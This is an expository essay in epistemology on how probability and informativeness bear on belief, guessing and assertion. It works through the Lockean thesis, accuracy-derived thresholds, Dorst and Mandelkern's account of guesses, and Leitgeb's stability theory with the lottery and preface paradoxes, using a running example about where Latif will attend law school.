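# Probability and informativeness as norms for belief and assertion under uncertainty

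## What is the difference between being confident, believing, guessing and asserting?

People seldom have conclusive evidence for what they think or say. A doctor, for example, may name a likely illness before the tests come back. Epistemologists ask how strong the evidence for a claim must be before a person may believe it, and philosophers of language ask the same about asserting it. Some answers depend only on how probable the claim is. On the best known of these, the Lockean thesis, a person may believe a claim once their confidence in it is high enough. Other answers also depend on how much the claim rules out, so a specific claim can be worth a larger risk of error. Developers of language models face the same choice when they decide whether a system should answer a question and how sure its answer should sound.

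### A question and its answers

*Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) describes a man named Latif, who has been accepted by four law schools. You do not know his preferences, but you know where earlier applicants with the same four offers went: 38% chose Yale, 30% Harvard, 20% Stanford and 12% New York University (NYU). If that is all you know, it seems reasonable to be 38% confident that Latif will choose Yale, 30% confident that he will choose Harvard, and so on. Someone then asks you where he will go.

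You might answer "Yale", the most likely single school. If you are right, that fully answers the question, but there is a 62% chance that you are wrong. "Yale or Harvard" is more likely to be right, at 68%, but doesn't tell the listener which of the two it is. "One of the four" is certain to be right, but it tells the listener nothing new.

To compare such answers exactly, Dorst and Mandelkern take over a standard model of questions from linguistics. Start with every possibility that the people talking have not already ruled out. The question "Where will Latif go?" sorts these possibilities into four groups, one for each school, so that every possibility falls into exactly one group. Each group is a complete answer. "Yale or Harvard" joins two of the groups and is only a partial answer. The informativeness of an answer is then the share of complete answers that it excludes:

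informativeness = (number of complete answers excluded) ÷ (number of complete answers in all)

| Answer | Probability | Schools excluded | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | Harvard, Stanford, NYU | 3/4 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | Stanford, NYU | 1/2 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | NYU | 1/4 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | none | 0 |

From the bottom row of the table up, the answers become more specific and less probable. Excluding NYU adds a quarter to informativeness and lowers probability by 12 points. Adding the next quarter lowers probability by another 20 points, and adding the last lowers it by 30.

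The score depends on the question. If someone asks only "Will Latif go to Yale?", there are two complete answers, yes and no, and "yes" excludes one of them, so its informativeness falls from 3/4 to 1/2. If a relative wants to know which coast to visit, "the east coast" settles her question and has a probability of 0.80, since it covers Yale, Harvard and NYU. As an answer to the original question, it would exclude only Stanford. Theories that count informativeness therefore have to specify the question under discussion, which is the one that the participants in a conversation or inquiry are trying to settle at that moment. A speaker may have stated it, or the participants may have to infer it from the context.

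Counting excluded answers is a crude way to measure information. "NYU" scores the same 3/4 as "Yale", although learning that Latif had picked the least likely school would surprise you far more. Dorst and Mandelkern accept this because either answer would settle the question completely. Irrelevant detail doesn't raise the score either, since "Yale, and my grandfather was bald" excludes the same three schools as "Yale". They also argue against the obvious alternative, which is to measure an answer by how much it improves the listener's opinions. Suppose everyone knows that a coin is biased 60% towards heads. Your guess about the next toss will not, and should not, change anybody's confidence, so the alternative measure would rate every guess as equally good. Yet only "heads" is a sensible guess. The argument seems sound for guesses like this, where speaker and listener share all their evidence.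 It is weaker when the speaker knows more than the listener, because the listener then learns something from the answer.

### From confidence to speech

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1 that obeys the laws of probability. A credence of 0.38 in "Yale" therefore requires a credence of 0.62 in "not Yale", and the credences in Yale and Harvard add up to a credence of 0.68 in "Yale or Harvard". Credences do not require you to take a side, so you can have all four in the Latif case and still have no view about where he will go.

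In the sense that matters here, you either believe that Latif will go to Yale or you do not. Philosophers dispute how belief relates to credence, or degree of confidence. Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, quotes the epistemologist Richard Foley's view that talk of belief is a simple way of sorting our degrees of confidence, and contrasts it with the dualist view that belief and credence are different attitudes that play different roles in our thinking. In ordinary use, "believe" is weaker than "be sure". As Dorst and Mandelkern point out, you can sensibly say that you are not sure it will rain but believe that it will. Some philosophers reserve "belief" for a firmer state, close to being sure, and this difference in usage probably explains part of the disagreement about how probable a belief must be.

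For Dorst and Mandelkern, a guess is the answer a person settles on when the evidence does not decide a question. It is a state of mind, distinct from the act of saying "my guess is Yale". A threat can change what you say without changing what you think. If someone threatens to punch you unless you name the exact number of jellybeans in a jar, you will name a number, say 457, with hardly any idea whether it is right. If they threaten to punch you for any mistake, you will keep quiet even if you do have an idea. "One of the four" is an odd reply to someone who has asked for a guess, but it is acceptable as a state of mind in which you decline to take a stand beyond what you are certain of.

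Guesses also depend on the question in a way that credences do not. If someone's credence that Latif will go to Yale is 0.38, "Yale" is a natural guess about where he will go. With the same credence, "yes" is a poor guess about whether he will go to Yale, because "no" is more likely.

To assert something is to tell an audience that it is so. This speech act has conditions that a speaker can fail to meet, and everyone agrees on at least one of them, that she should ordinarily not assert what she does not believe. A hedge, such as "I think" or "probably", weakens the speaker's commitment to what she says. Dorst and Mandelkern list a range of markers, from "Yale, surely" through "I think Yale" to "I'd guess Yale". They take them to indicate how much the speaker's answer rests on confidence that it is true and how much on a wish to be informative.

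A speaker who finds plain "Yale" too risky can say "Yale or Harvard", which is a different and more probable claim, or "I think Yale". Adding "I think" leaves the claim and its 38% probability unchanged and only weakens her commitment to it. From "Yale or Harvard", the listener learns that Stanford and NYU are less likely, but not which of the other two schools she favours. If she says "I think Yale", he learns her favourite but has to work out how confident she is.

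### Gaining truth and avoiding error

The idea that a good answer balances two things goes back to *The Will To Believe*, an 1897 essay by the American philosopher William James. James held that anyone who seeks knowledge is under two commands, to know the truth and to avoid error, and that these are "two separable laws". Avoiding one falsehood does not guarantee that you believe the truth, because you may believe a different falsehood or nothing on the matter at all. If Latif is going to Harvard, a person who gives up her belief in "Yale" has escaped one error, but she may next settle on "Stanford" or have no view.

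The two commands conflict because fully satisfying one comes at the expense of the other. A person who believes only what is certain will make no mistakes but will miss every truth that is uncertain. James was arguing against the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had written that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for every one" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James thought this rule put avoiding error ahead of finding truth, a priority that no evidence could establish. To him, it expressed a horror of being duped, and a person might reasonably fear other things more. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

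Later writers have taken more from this than James offered. He defended belief ahead of the evidence only when the choice is live for the person, unavoidable, and momentous, and intellectual grounds cannot settle it. For most scientific and everyday questions, he thought it wise to suspend judgment until the evidence arrives. That advice would presumably cover a bystander's opinion about Latif's law school. James also did not measure how informative a truth is. "One of the four" is true, so believing it would trivially satisfy both of his commands. Dorst and Mandelkern drop his restriction to momentous choices and replace the aim of gaining truth with the aim of gaining informative truth. The table above illustrates James's conflict only with that second change.

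Probability and informativeness conflict for only some pairs of answers. "Harvard" excludes as many schools as "Yale" but is less probable, so neither aim favors it. "Not Yale" (62%, informativeness 1/4) is both less probable and less informative than "Yale or Harvard" (68%, informativeness 1/2). But "Yale" is more informative than "Yale or Harvard" and less probable, and the credences and the number of excluded schools don't determine which of the two to choose.

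The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, found the same conflict in conversation. He proposed that people talking to each other normally cooperate towards some shared purpose and expect one another to follow certain maxims. Two maxims of quantity ask a speaker to give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. If you are helping someone mend a car and he needs four screws, he expects you to hand him four, rather than two or six. The maxims of quality consist of a general instruction to try to say what is true and two specific ones, which are not to say what you believe to be false and "do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence". Grice noticed that these demands can clash, as when a friend asks for the name of Latif's school and the speaker cannot be as informative as the exchange requires without going beyond her evidence.

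In James the balance depends on the thinker's temperament, on what she hopes for and fears, whereas in Grice the purpose of the exchange determines how much information is enough. The clash is therefore milder with the relative who only wants to know which coast to visit than with the friend who wants the name of the school. Grice also treated some of his maxims as more urgent than others. He thought a long-winded speaker deserves milder criticism than one who says what he believes to be false, and he considered whether the maxim against such falsehoods is so basic that the others apply only once a speaker has satisfied it. But he did not quantify adequate evidence, and later theories of assertion disagree about whether a probability of 38% is adequate for "Yale" when no other school is more probable.

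### Locke on proportioning assent

The Lockean thesis is named after remarks by the English philosopher John Locke. In the late seventeenth century, he wrote in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that we ought to regulate our assent by the grounds of probability. He thought that certain knowledge was rare and that people could not rely on it alone. A man who refused to eat until he had proof that the food would nourish him would have little to do but "sit still and perish". Where people lack knowledge, they have to use judgment, and Locke accordingly defines belief as accepting a proposition as true on persuasive arguments, without certain knowledge that it is true.

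Locke advises people to examine all the grounds for and against a proposition, then accept or reject it with a firmness that matches "the preponderancy of the greater grounds of probability" on one side or the other. The grounds are a person's own experience and other people's testimony, so the same report can deserve different degrees of assent from different hearers. In Locke's story, a Dutch ambassador tells the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes freezes hard enough in winter to bear an elephant. The king, who has never met anything like it, concludes that the ambassador is lying.

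Locke himself describes a scale of assent that runs from full assurance down through conjecture to doubt and distrust, and he thought it impossible to reduce its degrees to precise rules. He gives no number at which belief begins. Foley added the threshold, and Silva speaks only of Locke's "suggestive remarks". Locke also used "guess" for a weak degree of assent, somewhere below belief, whereas a guess in Dorst and Mandelkern's sense is a person's answer to a question and can have any probability. In these passages, Locke gives a claim no credit for being informative. Someone who followed him literally would give "Yale" a modest assent, "Yale or Harvard" a firmer one and "one of the four" the firmest, but would not yet have said which of the three to adopt as an answer.

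### Two questions

Locke was writing about what goes on in a person's mind and Grice about what a person says to others, so a rule for one need not apply to the other. You may believe that Latif will go to Yale but have good reason not to say so, for instance if his landlord in New Haven would turn away other tenants because of what you said. A sincere assertion can also be improper. Kneer and Marsili, in *The truth about assertion and retraction*, quote Augustine as saying that a man who says what he believes does not lie, even if it is false. He adds that the man may still be at fault if he ought not to have believed it or if he thinks he knows what he does not know.

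Philosophers have since proposed several conditions for proper assertion. Kneer and Marsili divide the main candidates into factive norms, which only true claims can satisfy, and non-factive norms. The factive norms require that the speaker know the claim or only that it be true, while the non-factive norms require that she believe it rationally or only that she believe it. All of these except the truth norm require belief, since knowing something is usually taken to include believing it. That is a reason to ask what a person may believe about Latif before asking what she may tell his landlord.

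## Why tie belief to a threshold of probability?

Suppose you may believe a claim about Latif once your credence in it is above 0.75. You may then believe that he will go to Yale, Harvard or Stanford (0.88), and that he will study on the east coast (0.80). You may not believe "Yale or Harvard" (0.68), let alone "Yale" (0.38). If the threshold drops to 0.6, "Yale or Harvard" becomes permissible, and so does "not Yale" (0.62). Under such a rule, whether you may believe a claim depends only on your credence in it, regardless of how specific the claim is or what anyone has asked you.

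### Foley's thesis and its versions

Silva uses the name "Threshold View" for Foley's view that belief is just sufficient confidence. He separates it from the Lockean thesis, which says that it is rational for you to believe a claim just when it is rational for you to have a sufficiently high credence in it. The Threshold View implies the Lockean thesis, because if belief is simply high credence, then rational belief is simply rational high credence. The Lockean thesis does not imply the Threshold View, because a dualist, who rejects the Threshold View, may still hold that a reasonable person believes a claim just when their credence in it is sufficiently high.

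A critic can also accept that belief requires high credence, so that nobody should believe "Yale", but deny the other half of the thesis, that high credence is enough. On her view, you could have a credence of 0.88 that Latif will not choose NYU and still not be entitled to believe it.

Lockeans also disagree about the threshold. Some want a single threshold for every claim, while others let it vary with the claim and the context, as Dorst does in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*. Few name a number, and Silva finds little agreement beyond the idea that it lies between 0.5 and 1.

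The Lockean thesis is appealing partly because it connects two subjects with a single principle. Epistemologists traditionally studied belief, knowledge and justification, while probabilists studied degrees of confidence, or credences. As probabilists explained more, it became harder to say what a theory of belief still had to explain. According to the Lockean thesis, once the laws of probability and the evidence have fixed your credences, the threshold determines what you may believe.

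Wheeler (2014) reports in *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief* that the probabilist Richard Jeffrey thought this bargain wasted information. With a threshold of 0.75, credences of 0.76 and 0.99 both count as belief, so someone who hears only that you believe a claim cannot tell which credence you have. That is a good reason to use credences rather than beliefs when you calculate a risk. It is a weaker reason to give up the word "believe", since grades are useful even though an A doesn't show whether the score was 91 or 98.

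Nobody can say exactly how confident you must be to believe something, but that doesn't seem fatal to the threshold view either. Dorst compares belief to flatness. People call roads flat without knowing exactly how much slope is too much; a flat road is one that is flat enough for the purpose at hand, and a believed claim is one you are confident enough of. If "believe" is vague in ordinary use, the threshold ought to be vague as well. It would be more worrying if there were no reason for the threshold to lie near 0.9 rather than near 0.7. Easwaran (2015) raises this objection to the usual Bayesian account in *Dr. Truthlove*, and he and Dorst both derive the threshold from something else.

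### Deriving the threshold from accuracy

The derivation extends an older programme. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used the value of accuracy to defend the laws of probability as norms for credence. Siscoe's *Accuracy Across Doxastic Attitudes* recounts how epistemologists have more recently tried the same approach with belief. Easwaran imagines a Dr. Truthlove, who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. She gains an amount R (for "right") for each true belief and loses an amount W (for "wrong") for each false one. She gains and loses nothing when she suspends judgment. The two amounts correspond to William James's two commands, and Easwaran follows James in treating their relative size as a feature of the person's temperament.

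Let c be her credence in a claim. If she believes it, she has a chance c of gaining R and a chance 1 − c of losing W, so the expected value of believing it is

cR − (1 − c)W.

Suspending judgment has an expected value of 0. Believing is therefore better when cR is greater than (1 − c)W. Adding cW to both sides gives c(R + W) > W, and dividing by R + W gives

c > W/(R + W).

The right-hand side is the threshold. At exactly that credence, belief and suspension are equally good, so either is permissible. The threshold depends only on the ratio of W to R. If a false belief is as bad as a true one is good, the threshold is 1/2. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 3/4, and if it is nine times as bad, 9/10. The table applies these ratios to Latif, with R set at 1.

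| Claim | Credence | Expected value, W = 1 (threshold 0.5) | W = 3 (threshold 0.75) | W = 9 (threshold 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 0.38 | −0.24 | −1.48 | −5.20 |
| Yale or Harvard | 0.68 | 0.36 | −0.28 | −2.20 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.52 | −0.20 |
| One of the four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If someone considers a false belief nine times as bad as a true belief is good, they should believe only the claim in the bottom row, because every other claim about where Latif will go has a credence below 0.9. Conversely, someone who believes only what is at least 99% likely acts as though one false belief cancelled the value of 99 true ones.

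Dorst would not accept the column for W = 1. "Yale or NYU" and "Harvard or Stanford" each have a credence of 0.50, and exactly one of them must be true. If W equals R, believing both is sure to gain 1 and lose 1, which is no worse than believing neither. He thinks believing both is plainly wrong, just as it would be wrong to believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails. So he requires W to be larger than R, which puts the threshold above one half whenever it is the same for every claim.

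Dorst credits Easwaran with proving the threshold result first, but they use it for opposite purposes, and the formula is compatible with both. Dorst starts with credences and hopes to show that beliefs are nothing over and above them. Easwaran doubts that people have infinitely precise credences, and wants beliefs and the values R and W to be fundamental, with probabilities only summarising a person's pattern of belief.

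### What the derivation assumes

The calculation evaluates each claim separately. This requires separability, the assumption that the value of a set of beliefs is the sum of the values of its members. It also requires extensionality, the assumption that the value of a belief depends only on whether it is true, so every true belief gains the same R and every false one loses the same W. The argument does not assume that beliefs must be consistent, or that a person must believe what follows from her other beliefs. Easwaran and Dorst want any such requirement to follow from the pursuit of accuracy.

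The scoring rule excludes some inconsistent beliefs. A person who believes both "Yale" and "not Yale" is certain to have one true belief and one false one. With R = 1 and W = 3, she scores −2 whichever school Latif chooses, when she could have scored 0 by believing neither. Easwaran calls this irrational because the person can see in advance that another set of beliefs would do better. But the argument allows some larger sets of beliefs that cannot all be true, as in the lottery and preface paradoxes. According to Dorst, earlier decision-theoretic accounts, such as Isaac Levi's, fail to be Lockean only because they require closure from the start.

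Separability is hard to accept fully. If you already believe "Yale", you probably do not gain a second full unit of value by also believing "Yale or Harvard", which follows from it. Dorst tries to avoid the assumption by letting the value of adding a belief depend on what the person already believes. He imagines her taking up claims one at a time. When she reaches the last claim, the same calculation as before gives a threshold for it. He argues that it should not matter which claim came last, just as renumbering an exam should not change the right answers, and concludes that every claim has a threshold, whatever else the person believes. That last step seems to need more support, because a critic can agree that the order makes no difference and still think that the other beliefs do. A claim could then have one threshold for a person who believes "Yale" and another for a person who does not.

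Extensionality keeps informativeness out of the calculation, because a true belief in "One of the four" gains the same R as a true belief in "Yale". With R and W fixed, a true belief in the more specific claim gains nothing extra to offset its greater risk of being false.

### Thresholds that vary with the claim

Dorst gives up extensionality because he thinks people apply different thresholds to different claims. For example, no single threshold fits the following three judgments. If you are about to toss a coin three times, you think it will land heads at least once, which has a probability of 0.875. If a study gives a probability of 0.9 that a new particle exists, you may well not believe it yet. And if three horses have chances of winning of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, you think the first will win.

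We can fix this by giving each claim p its own values, R_p for believing it truly and W_p for believing it falsely. Its threshold becomes W_p/(R_p + W_p), and the rest of the derivation stays the same. Dorst allows this because every inquiry has a purpose. A physicist who wants to know whether black holes destroy information gains little from learning that a garbage disposal destroys spoons, but a detective looking for a missing murder weapon might gain a lot.

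A question can change these values. In Dorst's example, Steve holds 480 tickets in a lottery of 1,000 and 520 other people hold one each. Before anyone asks, a true belief that a given person will win is worth 1 and a false one carries a penalty of 2, so the threshold is 2/3 and you have no belief about who will win. Then someone asks, "Who do you think will win?" She wants a name and won't mind much if it turns out to be wrong, so the penalty falls. Once it is below about 0.92, the threshold is below 0.48 and you think Steve will win. If a single rival holds the other 520 tickets, you think the rival will win once the threshold falls below 0.52. If Steve has five tickets and 995 people have one each, he is still the most likely winner, but the penalty would have to fall to about 0.005 before you thought he would win. Most people would reply that they have no idea, unless the questioner insisted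 on a best guess.

For "Yale" to become believable, the loss from naming the wrong school has to fall to about 0.61 of the gain from naming the right one. Suppose it falls to 0.6. The threshold for "Yale" is then 0.375, so you believe it at 0.38. You don't also believe "not Yale", though it is more likely, because Dorst requires that, whichever side of a question is true, you gain less by believing that side than you would lose by believing the other. So if the threshold for a claim is t, the threshold for its negation is above 1 − t. The threshold for "not Yale" is therefore above 0.625, slightly higher than your credence of 0.62.

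Letting the threshold vary has a drawback. With one threshold for everything, a person who may believe a claim may also believe any weaker claim that follows from it, because the weaker claim is at least as probable. With varying thresholds, this can fail. If "Yale" has a threshold of 0.375 and "Yale or Harvard" has one of 0.75, you believe that Latif will go to Yale but not that he will go to Yale or Harvard. Dorst raises the same worry with someone who believes that it will rain and snow but not that it will snow. By choosing thresholds after the fact, you could make almost any set of beliefs look Lockean. He replies that the thresholds are not free, since they come from the priorities of the inquiry. This is a fair answer, but it depends on an account of those priorities, and his formal condition restricts only a claim and its negation, so it does not rule out the odd combination about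 Yale and Harvard.

### What people mean by "think" and "believe"

Many philosophers find it absurd that you could believe a claim merely because it is probable. Dorst once agreed, but he says the linguistic observations in *Belief is Weak* (2016), by John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre, helped change his mind. People nearly always say "think" in conversation, though philosophers usually discuss "believe". Dorst counted both words in recorded conversations and found 95 uses of "think" and three of "believe".

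He follows Hawthorne and his co-authors in arguing that "think" does not name a weaker state than "believe." If it did, you could sensibly say that Tim thinks the dog is outside but doesn't believe she is. That sounds contradictory, whereas "Tim thinks the dog is outside, but he doesn't know she is" sounds fine. Saying that Tim believes she is outside but doesn't think so sounds just as bad. So the two verbs appear to pick out the same state, and that state seems tied to probability, since it is strange to say "The dog is probably outside, but I don't think she is" or "I think the dog is outside, but it's not likely that she is."

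People also form such opinions from statistics alone. They hear there is a 70% chance of rain and say they think it will rain. A professor who knows only that 90% of students get good grades in a class can tell a student she thinks he will find the class manageable. If you know nothing about Latif except where earlier applicants went, it would be natural to say you think he will go to Yale or Harvard.

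The dog example fits awkwardly with the horse example. If it is strange to think something and call it unlikely, it should be strange to think that a horse with a 45% chance will win, yet Dorst accepts that you think so. His theory can explain this. Saying "but it's not likely" raises the question of whether the horse will win or lose, and "lose" is the better answer to that question. The sentence would then sound bad because it changes the question halfway through. That seems plausible, but it means that we cannot conclude from the oddity of such sentences alone that thinking something requires a credence above one half.

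A critic might also say that people who answer "Who do you think will win?" are being cooperative and don't believe what they say. Dorst points out that when people are asked who they are *sure* will win, they answer that they aren't sure of anyone. If cooperation explained the first answer, they should have named someone in the second case too.

This evidence supports a claim about the English words "think" and "believe". Dorst considers that enough, because if the sentence "You believe that your ticket will lose" is true, then you believe that your ticket will lose. His opponents can concede the point about English and say that they always meant the firmer state. The remaining question is whether that state exists and whether a theory of rational thought needs it.

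### Belief as a premise for reasoning

Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder think that to believe something is to be disposed to treat it as true in your reasoning. Suppose that Latif's aunt keeps a spare room in New York in case he chooses NYU. She could let it for the year and gain $1,000, but if he then needed it, finding him another would leave her $10,000 worse off. Her credence that he will not come is 0.88. If she treats "he isn't coming" as a premise, she should let the room, because it won't be needed. If she takes the 12% chance that he comes into account, letting the room has an expected value of 0.88 × $1,000 − 0.12 × $10,000, a loss of $320. With a Lockean threshold of 0.75, she believes that he isn't coming, even though she should not rely on that belief when deciding whether to let the room.

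One response is to let the threshold rise with the stakes. By the same arithmetic that gave W/(R + W), letting the room is worthwhile only if her credence is above 10,000/11,000, or about 0.91. On this view, which Ross and Schroeder (2011) call pragmatic credal reductivism in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, belief is credence above a threshold that depends on practical factors. The view would explain why a person's knowledge might depend on what is at stake for her. Ross and Schroeder argue that their own account explains this equally well and agrees far better with claims about belief that are hard to deny. One difficulty with a moving threshold is that the aunt may have several decisions to make at once. A credence of 0.88 is more than enough for deciding not to buy Latif a map of New York, so she would believe that he isn't coming when she thinks about the map but not when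 she thinks about the room.

Practical factors may also matter in ways that don't depend on what the believer does. In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) discuss a man who has resisted drinking at a reception. His wife smells wine that somebody else spilled on his sleeve and concludes that he has relapsed. Her mistake seems to hurt him whatever she does next. Quanbeck and Worsnip also let practical considerations shift a kind of threshold for belief, though in a different way from the views they oppose.

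Another objection, which Dorst attributes to Lara Buchak and Julia Staffel, is that belief needs more than statistical evidence. All your evidence about Latif is statistical. A friend might instead tell you that Latif has turned NYU down, and she might be reliable enough to leave you with the same credence of 0.88. Many people would say that you may believe the friend but should not form a belief from the records of past applicants. Any theory that makes belief depend only on your credence and the value of a true or false belief has to treat the two cases alike. This threatens the claim that high credence is enough for belief, and changing the threshold does not help.

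Dorst accepts that 0.88 confidence cannot serve as a premise, rule out the alternatives or require better evidence than statistics, but he denies that belief has to do these things. He assigns these roles to being sure, or taking something for granted, which he represents as a credence of 1. You are sure only that Latif will go to one of the four schools, so only that can serve as a premise. This account handles the aunt's case well, since she should not take it for granted that her nephew will stay away. It handles the friend's case less well, because after hearing from her you are still at 0.88, no more certain than you were with the records, and the difference that Buchak and Staffel care about is lost. Dorst could say that what counts as certain shifts with the context, and that people ordinarily take a friend's word for granted. But then your credence in that context would be 1, not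 0.88, and he would need to explain why testimony has this effect and statistics do not.

Dorst also argues that there is no separate state of belief. He compares belief to an invented attitude, "thredence", which a person has whenever her credence is between 0.3 and 0.4. Her credences already explain everything she does, so thredence adds nothing to our picture of her mind. If rational belief likewise follows from credence together with the priorities of the context, belief adds nothing either. The argument succeeds only if credences can explain everything that beliefs are meant to explain, and some philosophers reply that people need beliefs because they cannot consider every possibility at once. Dorst answers that we can describe imperfect thinkers with multiple sets of precise credences instead of one. That may describe them accurately, but it does not explain how they get through a long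 piece of reasoning, because multiple sets are harder to reason with than one.

If you are certain of each of two claims, you are certain of both together. Many philosophers want belief to have this property too. But if your credence in each claim is 0.88, your credence in both together can be as low as 0.76.

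## What do the lottery and preface paradoxes do to the threshold?

With a threshold of 0.75, you believe that Latif will not go to NYU (0.88) and that he will not go to Stanford (0.80). If both beliefs are true, he will go to Yale or Harvard. Yet you do not believe that he will go to Yale or Harvard, because your credence in it is only 0.68. Since he cannot go to both NYU and Stanford, the chance that one of your two beliefs is false is 12% plus 20%, or 32%.

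These beliefs violate closure, the principle that you should believe whatever follows logically from your beliefs taken together. With a single threshold, you may still believe whatever follows from any one of your beliefs. Closure fails only when you combine premises, because their risks of error can add up.

If the threshold falls to 0.6, you also believe "not Harvard" (0.70) and "not Yale" (0.62). You then believe of each school that Latif will not go there, although you are certain that he will go to one of them. The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg devised around 1960, and the preface paradox, which the logician David Makinson devised in 1965, suggest that the same conflict can arise at any threshold below 1.

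### The lottery and the preface

Kyburg imagined a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose you may believe a claim once your credence in it is above 0.99. Your credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so you may believe that it will. The same goes for every other ticket. If you may also join your beliefs together, you may believe that all 1,000 tickets will lose. But you know that one of them will win, so you end up believing a contradiction. The argument relies on three principles:

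- You may believe any claim in which your credence is above the threshold.
- If you may believe each of two claims, you may believe both together.
- You may not believe a contradiction.

Raising the threshold to 0.9999 does not help, because a lottery with more than 10,000 tickets produces the same result. A threshold of 1 would avoid the problem, but then you could believe only what you are certain of, and people ordinarily believe much more than that. A Lockean cannot respond by believing contradictions either, because a contradiction has a probability of 0. But she can hold many beliefs that cannot all be true, provided she does not combine them into one.

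Makinson's paradox is about prefaces in which authors take the blame for any remaining mistakes. Suppose a historian has written a book that makes 300 claims. She has checked each one carefully enough to be 99% confident of it, and errors in different claims are independent of one another. Her credence that the whole book is correct is then 0.99^300, or about 0.05. With a threshold of 0.95, she believes each of the 300 claims, but she also believes that at least one of them is false, because her credence in that is 0.951. These 301 beliefs cannot all be true, yet she seems entirely reasonable in holding them.

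The preface is a harder case than the lottery for defenders of closure. In the lottery, they can say that nobody should believe that a ticket will lose, because the only evidence for it is a statistic. But the historian has documents to support each claim, and if she may not believe those claims, it is hard to see what she may believe. Defenders of closure therefore have to say either that she should give up some of her carefully checked claims or that she may believe the whole book is correct, even though her credence in that is only 0.05.

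### Giving up closure

Kyburg did not think his lottery was really a paradox. He kept the threshold and denied that you may always believe the conjunction of two things you believe, and he called an essay on the subject "Conjunctivitis". Foley gives the same answer on behalf of the Lockean thesis. It also fits the derivation of the threshold from accuracy. With a threshold of 0.99, a true belief gains 1 point and a false one loses 99. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, you are therefore certain to score 999 − 99 = 900 if you believe of every ticket that it will lose, compared with 0 if you suspend judgment about all of them.

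Lockeans can still criticize some inconsistent beliefs. In *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, Hawthorne and Bovens (1999) follow Foley and use versions of both paradoxes to work out how a person's beliefs must fit her degrees of confidence. One constraint seems to come from the lottery. Your doubt about a claim is 1 minus your credence in it. If several claims cannot all be true, at least one must be false, so your doubts about them must add up to at least 1. With a threshold of 0.75, each doubt is below 0.25, so you need at least five beliefs to get an inconsistent set. With a threshold of 0.99, you need at least 101. At either threshold, a critic who derives a contradiction from three of your beliefs has shown that you made a mistake.

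Arguments do lose some force, however. You can accept both premises of an argument, see that it is valid, and still decline to believe the conclusion, as you do with "Yale or Harvard". A Lockean will say this is as it should be, since each step can lose some probability. In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, Makinson treats conjunction as a "lossy" rule, unreliable for uncertain claims but still useful. If your credence in each of two premises is 0.99, your credence in both together is at least 0.98, and you can usually ignore the loss, but you can't if there are 300 premises. This seems right to me as an account of long arguments, but it means that someone who knows which claims she believes, but not how strongly, can't tell how far she can safely reason from them.

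Planning raises a similar problem. Suppose Latif's parents keep a storage unit in New York in case he goes to NYU and a car in California in case he goes to Stanford. They give up the unit because they believe he will not go to NYU, and they sell the car because they believe he will not go to Stanford. There is a 32% chance that they will regret one of these decisions, and they do not believe the claim that would justify both, that he will go to Yale or Harvard. The Lockean can say that they should have planned with their credences, but this is open to the earlier reply that people need beliefs because they cannot consider every possibility at once.

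### Leitgeb's stable beliefs

Other philosophers keep closure and change the rule for belief. If your beliefs are closed and the question has a finite number of complete answers, the conjunction of all your beliefs is your strongest belief, and you believe exactly what follows from it. A theory of belief therefore only has to specify which claim may be your strongest belief.

In *The Stability Theory of Belief*, Leitgeb (2014) requires the strongest belief to be stable. In the simplest version, a claim is stable if its probability stays above 1/2 when you learn anything compatible with the claim. This holds exactly when each complete answer the claim includes is more probable than all the excluded answers put together, so you can test for stability without checking every possible piece of evidence.

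"Yale, Harvard or Stanford" passes the test, because even Stanford, the least likely school it includes, is more probable (0.20) than NYU, the only school it excludes (0.12). The worst news compatible with it would be that Latif has narrowed his choice to Stanford and NYU, and its probability would then still be 0.20/0.32, or about 0.63. "Yale or Harvard" narrowly fails, because Harvard has a probability of 0.30 and the two excluded schools have 0.32 between them. If you learned that Latif had turned down Yale, the probability of "Yale or Harvard" would fall to 0.30/0.62, or about 0.48. "Yale" fails by a wide margin (0.38 against 0.62). So the strongest stable claim is "Yale, Harvard or Stanford". You believe that he will not go to NYU, but you no longer believe that he will not go to Stanford, and closure holds.

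In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, every ticket is equally likely to win, so you cannot exclude some and keep the rest. You believe only that one of them will win. This avoids the paradox, but what you believe depends on the question. If you ask only whether ticket 1 will win, the complete answers are "yes" and "no", and "no" is stable with probability 0.999. Similarly, you may believe that Latif will live on the east coast (0.80) when a relative asks which coast he will live on, but not when the question is which school he will choose.

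In the preface paradox, what the historian may believe can depend heavily on the question she considers. If she asks how many errors her book contains, she may believe that there are at most six, which is a sensible belief with a probability of about 0.97. If she instead considers every combination of true and false claims in the book, the only uncertain thing she may believe is that the 300 claims are not all false. She is then not permitted to believe any individual claim in her book, and it would be odd if she lost those beliefs merely by considering the claims one by one.

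### When a Lockean can have closure too

A plain threshold sometimes gives deductively closed beliefs without any extra rule. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, prove exactly when this happens. They look for a "step" in your credences, which is a possibility more probable than all the less probable ones combined, provided there is at least one. If there is no step, no threshold between 1/2 and 1 gives you closed beliefs that go beyond what you are certain of.

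In the Latif case, the only step is at Stanford, because its probability of 0.20 is greater than the remaining 0.12. With a threshold between 0.80 and 0.88, you believe "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" and whatever follows from it, as on Leitgeb's theory. With a threshold above 0.88, you believe only what is certain. With a threshold between 0.5 and 0.80, closure fails. A fair lottery has no step, so with 1,000 tickets your beliefs are closed only if the threshold is too high for you to believe of any ticket that it will lose.

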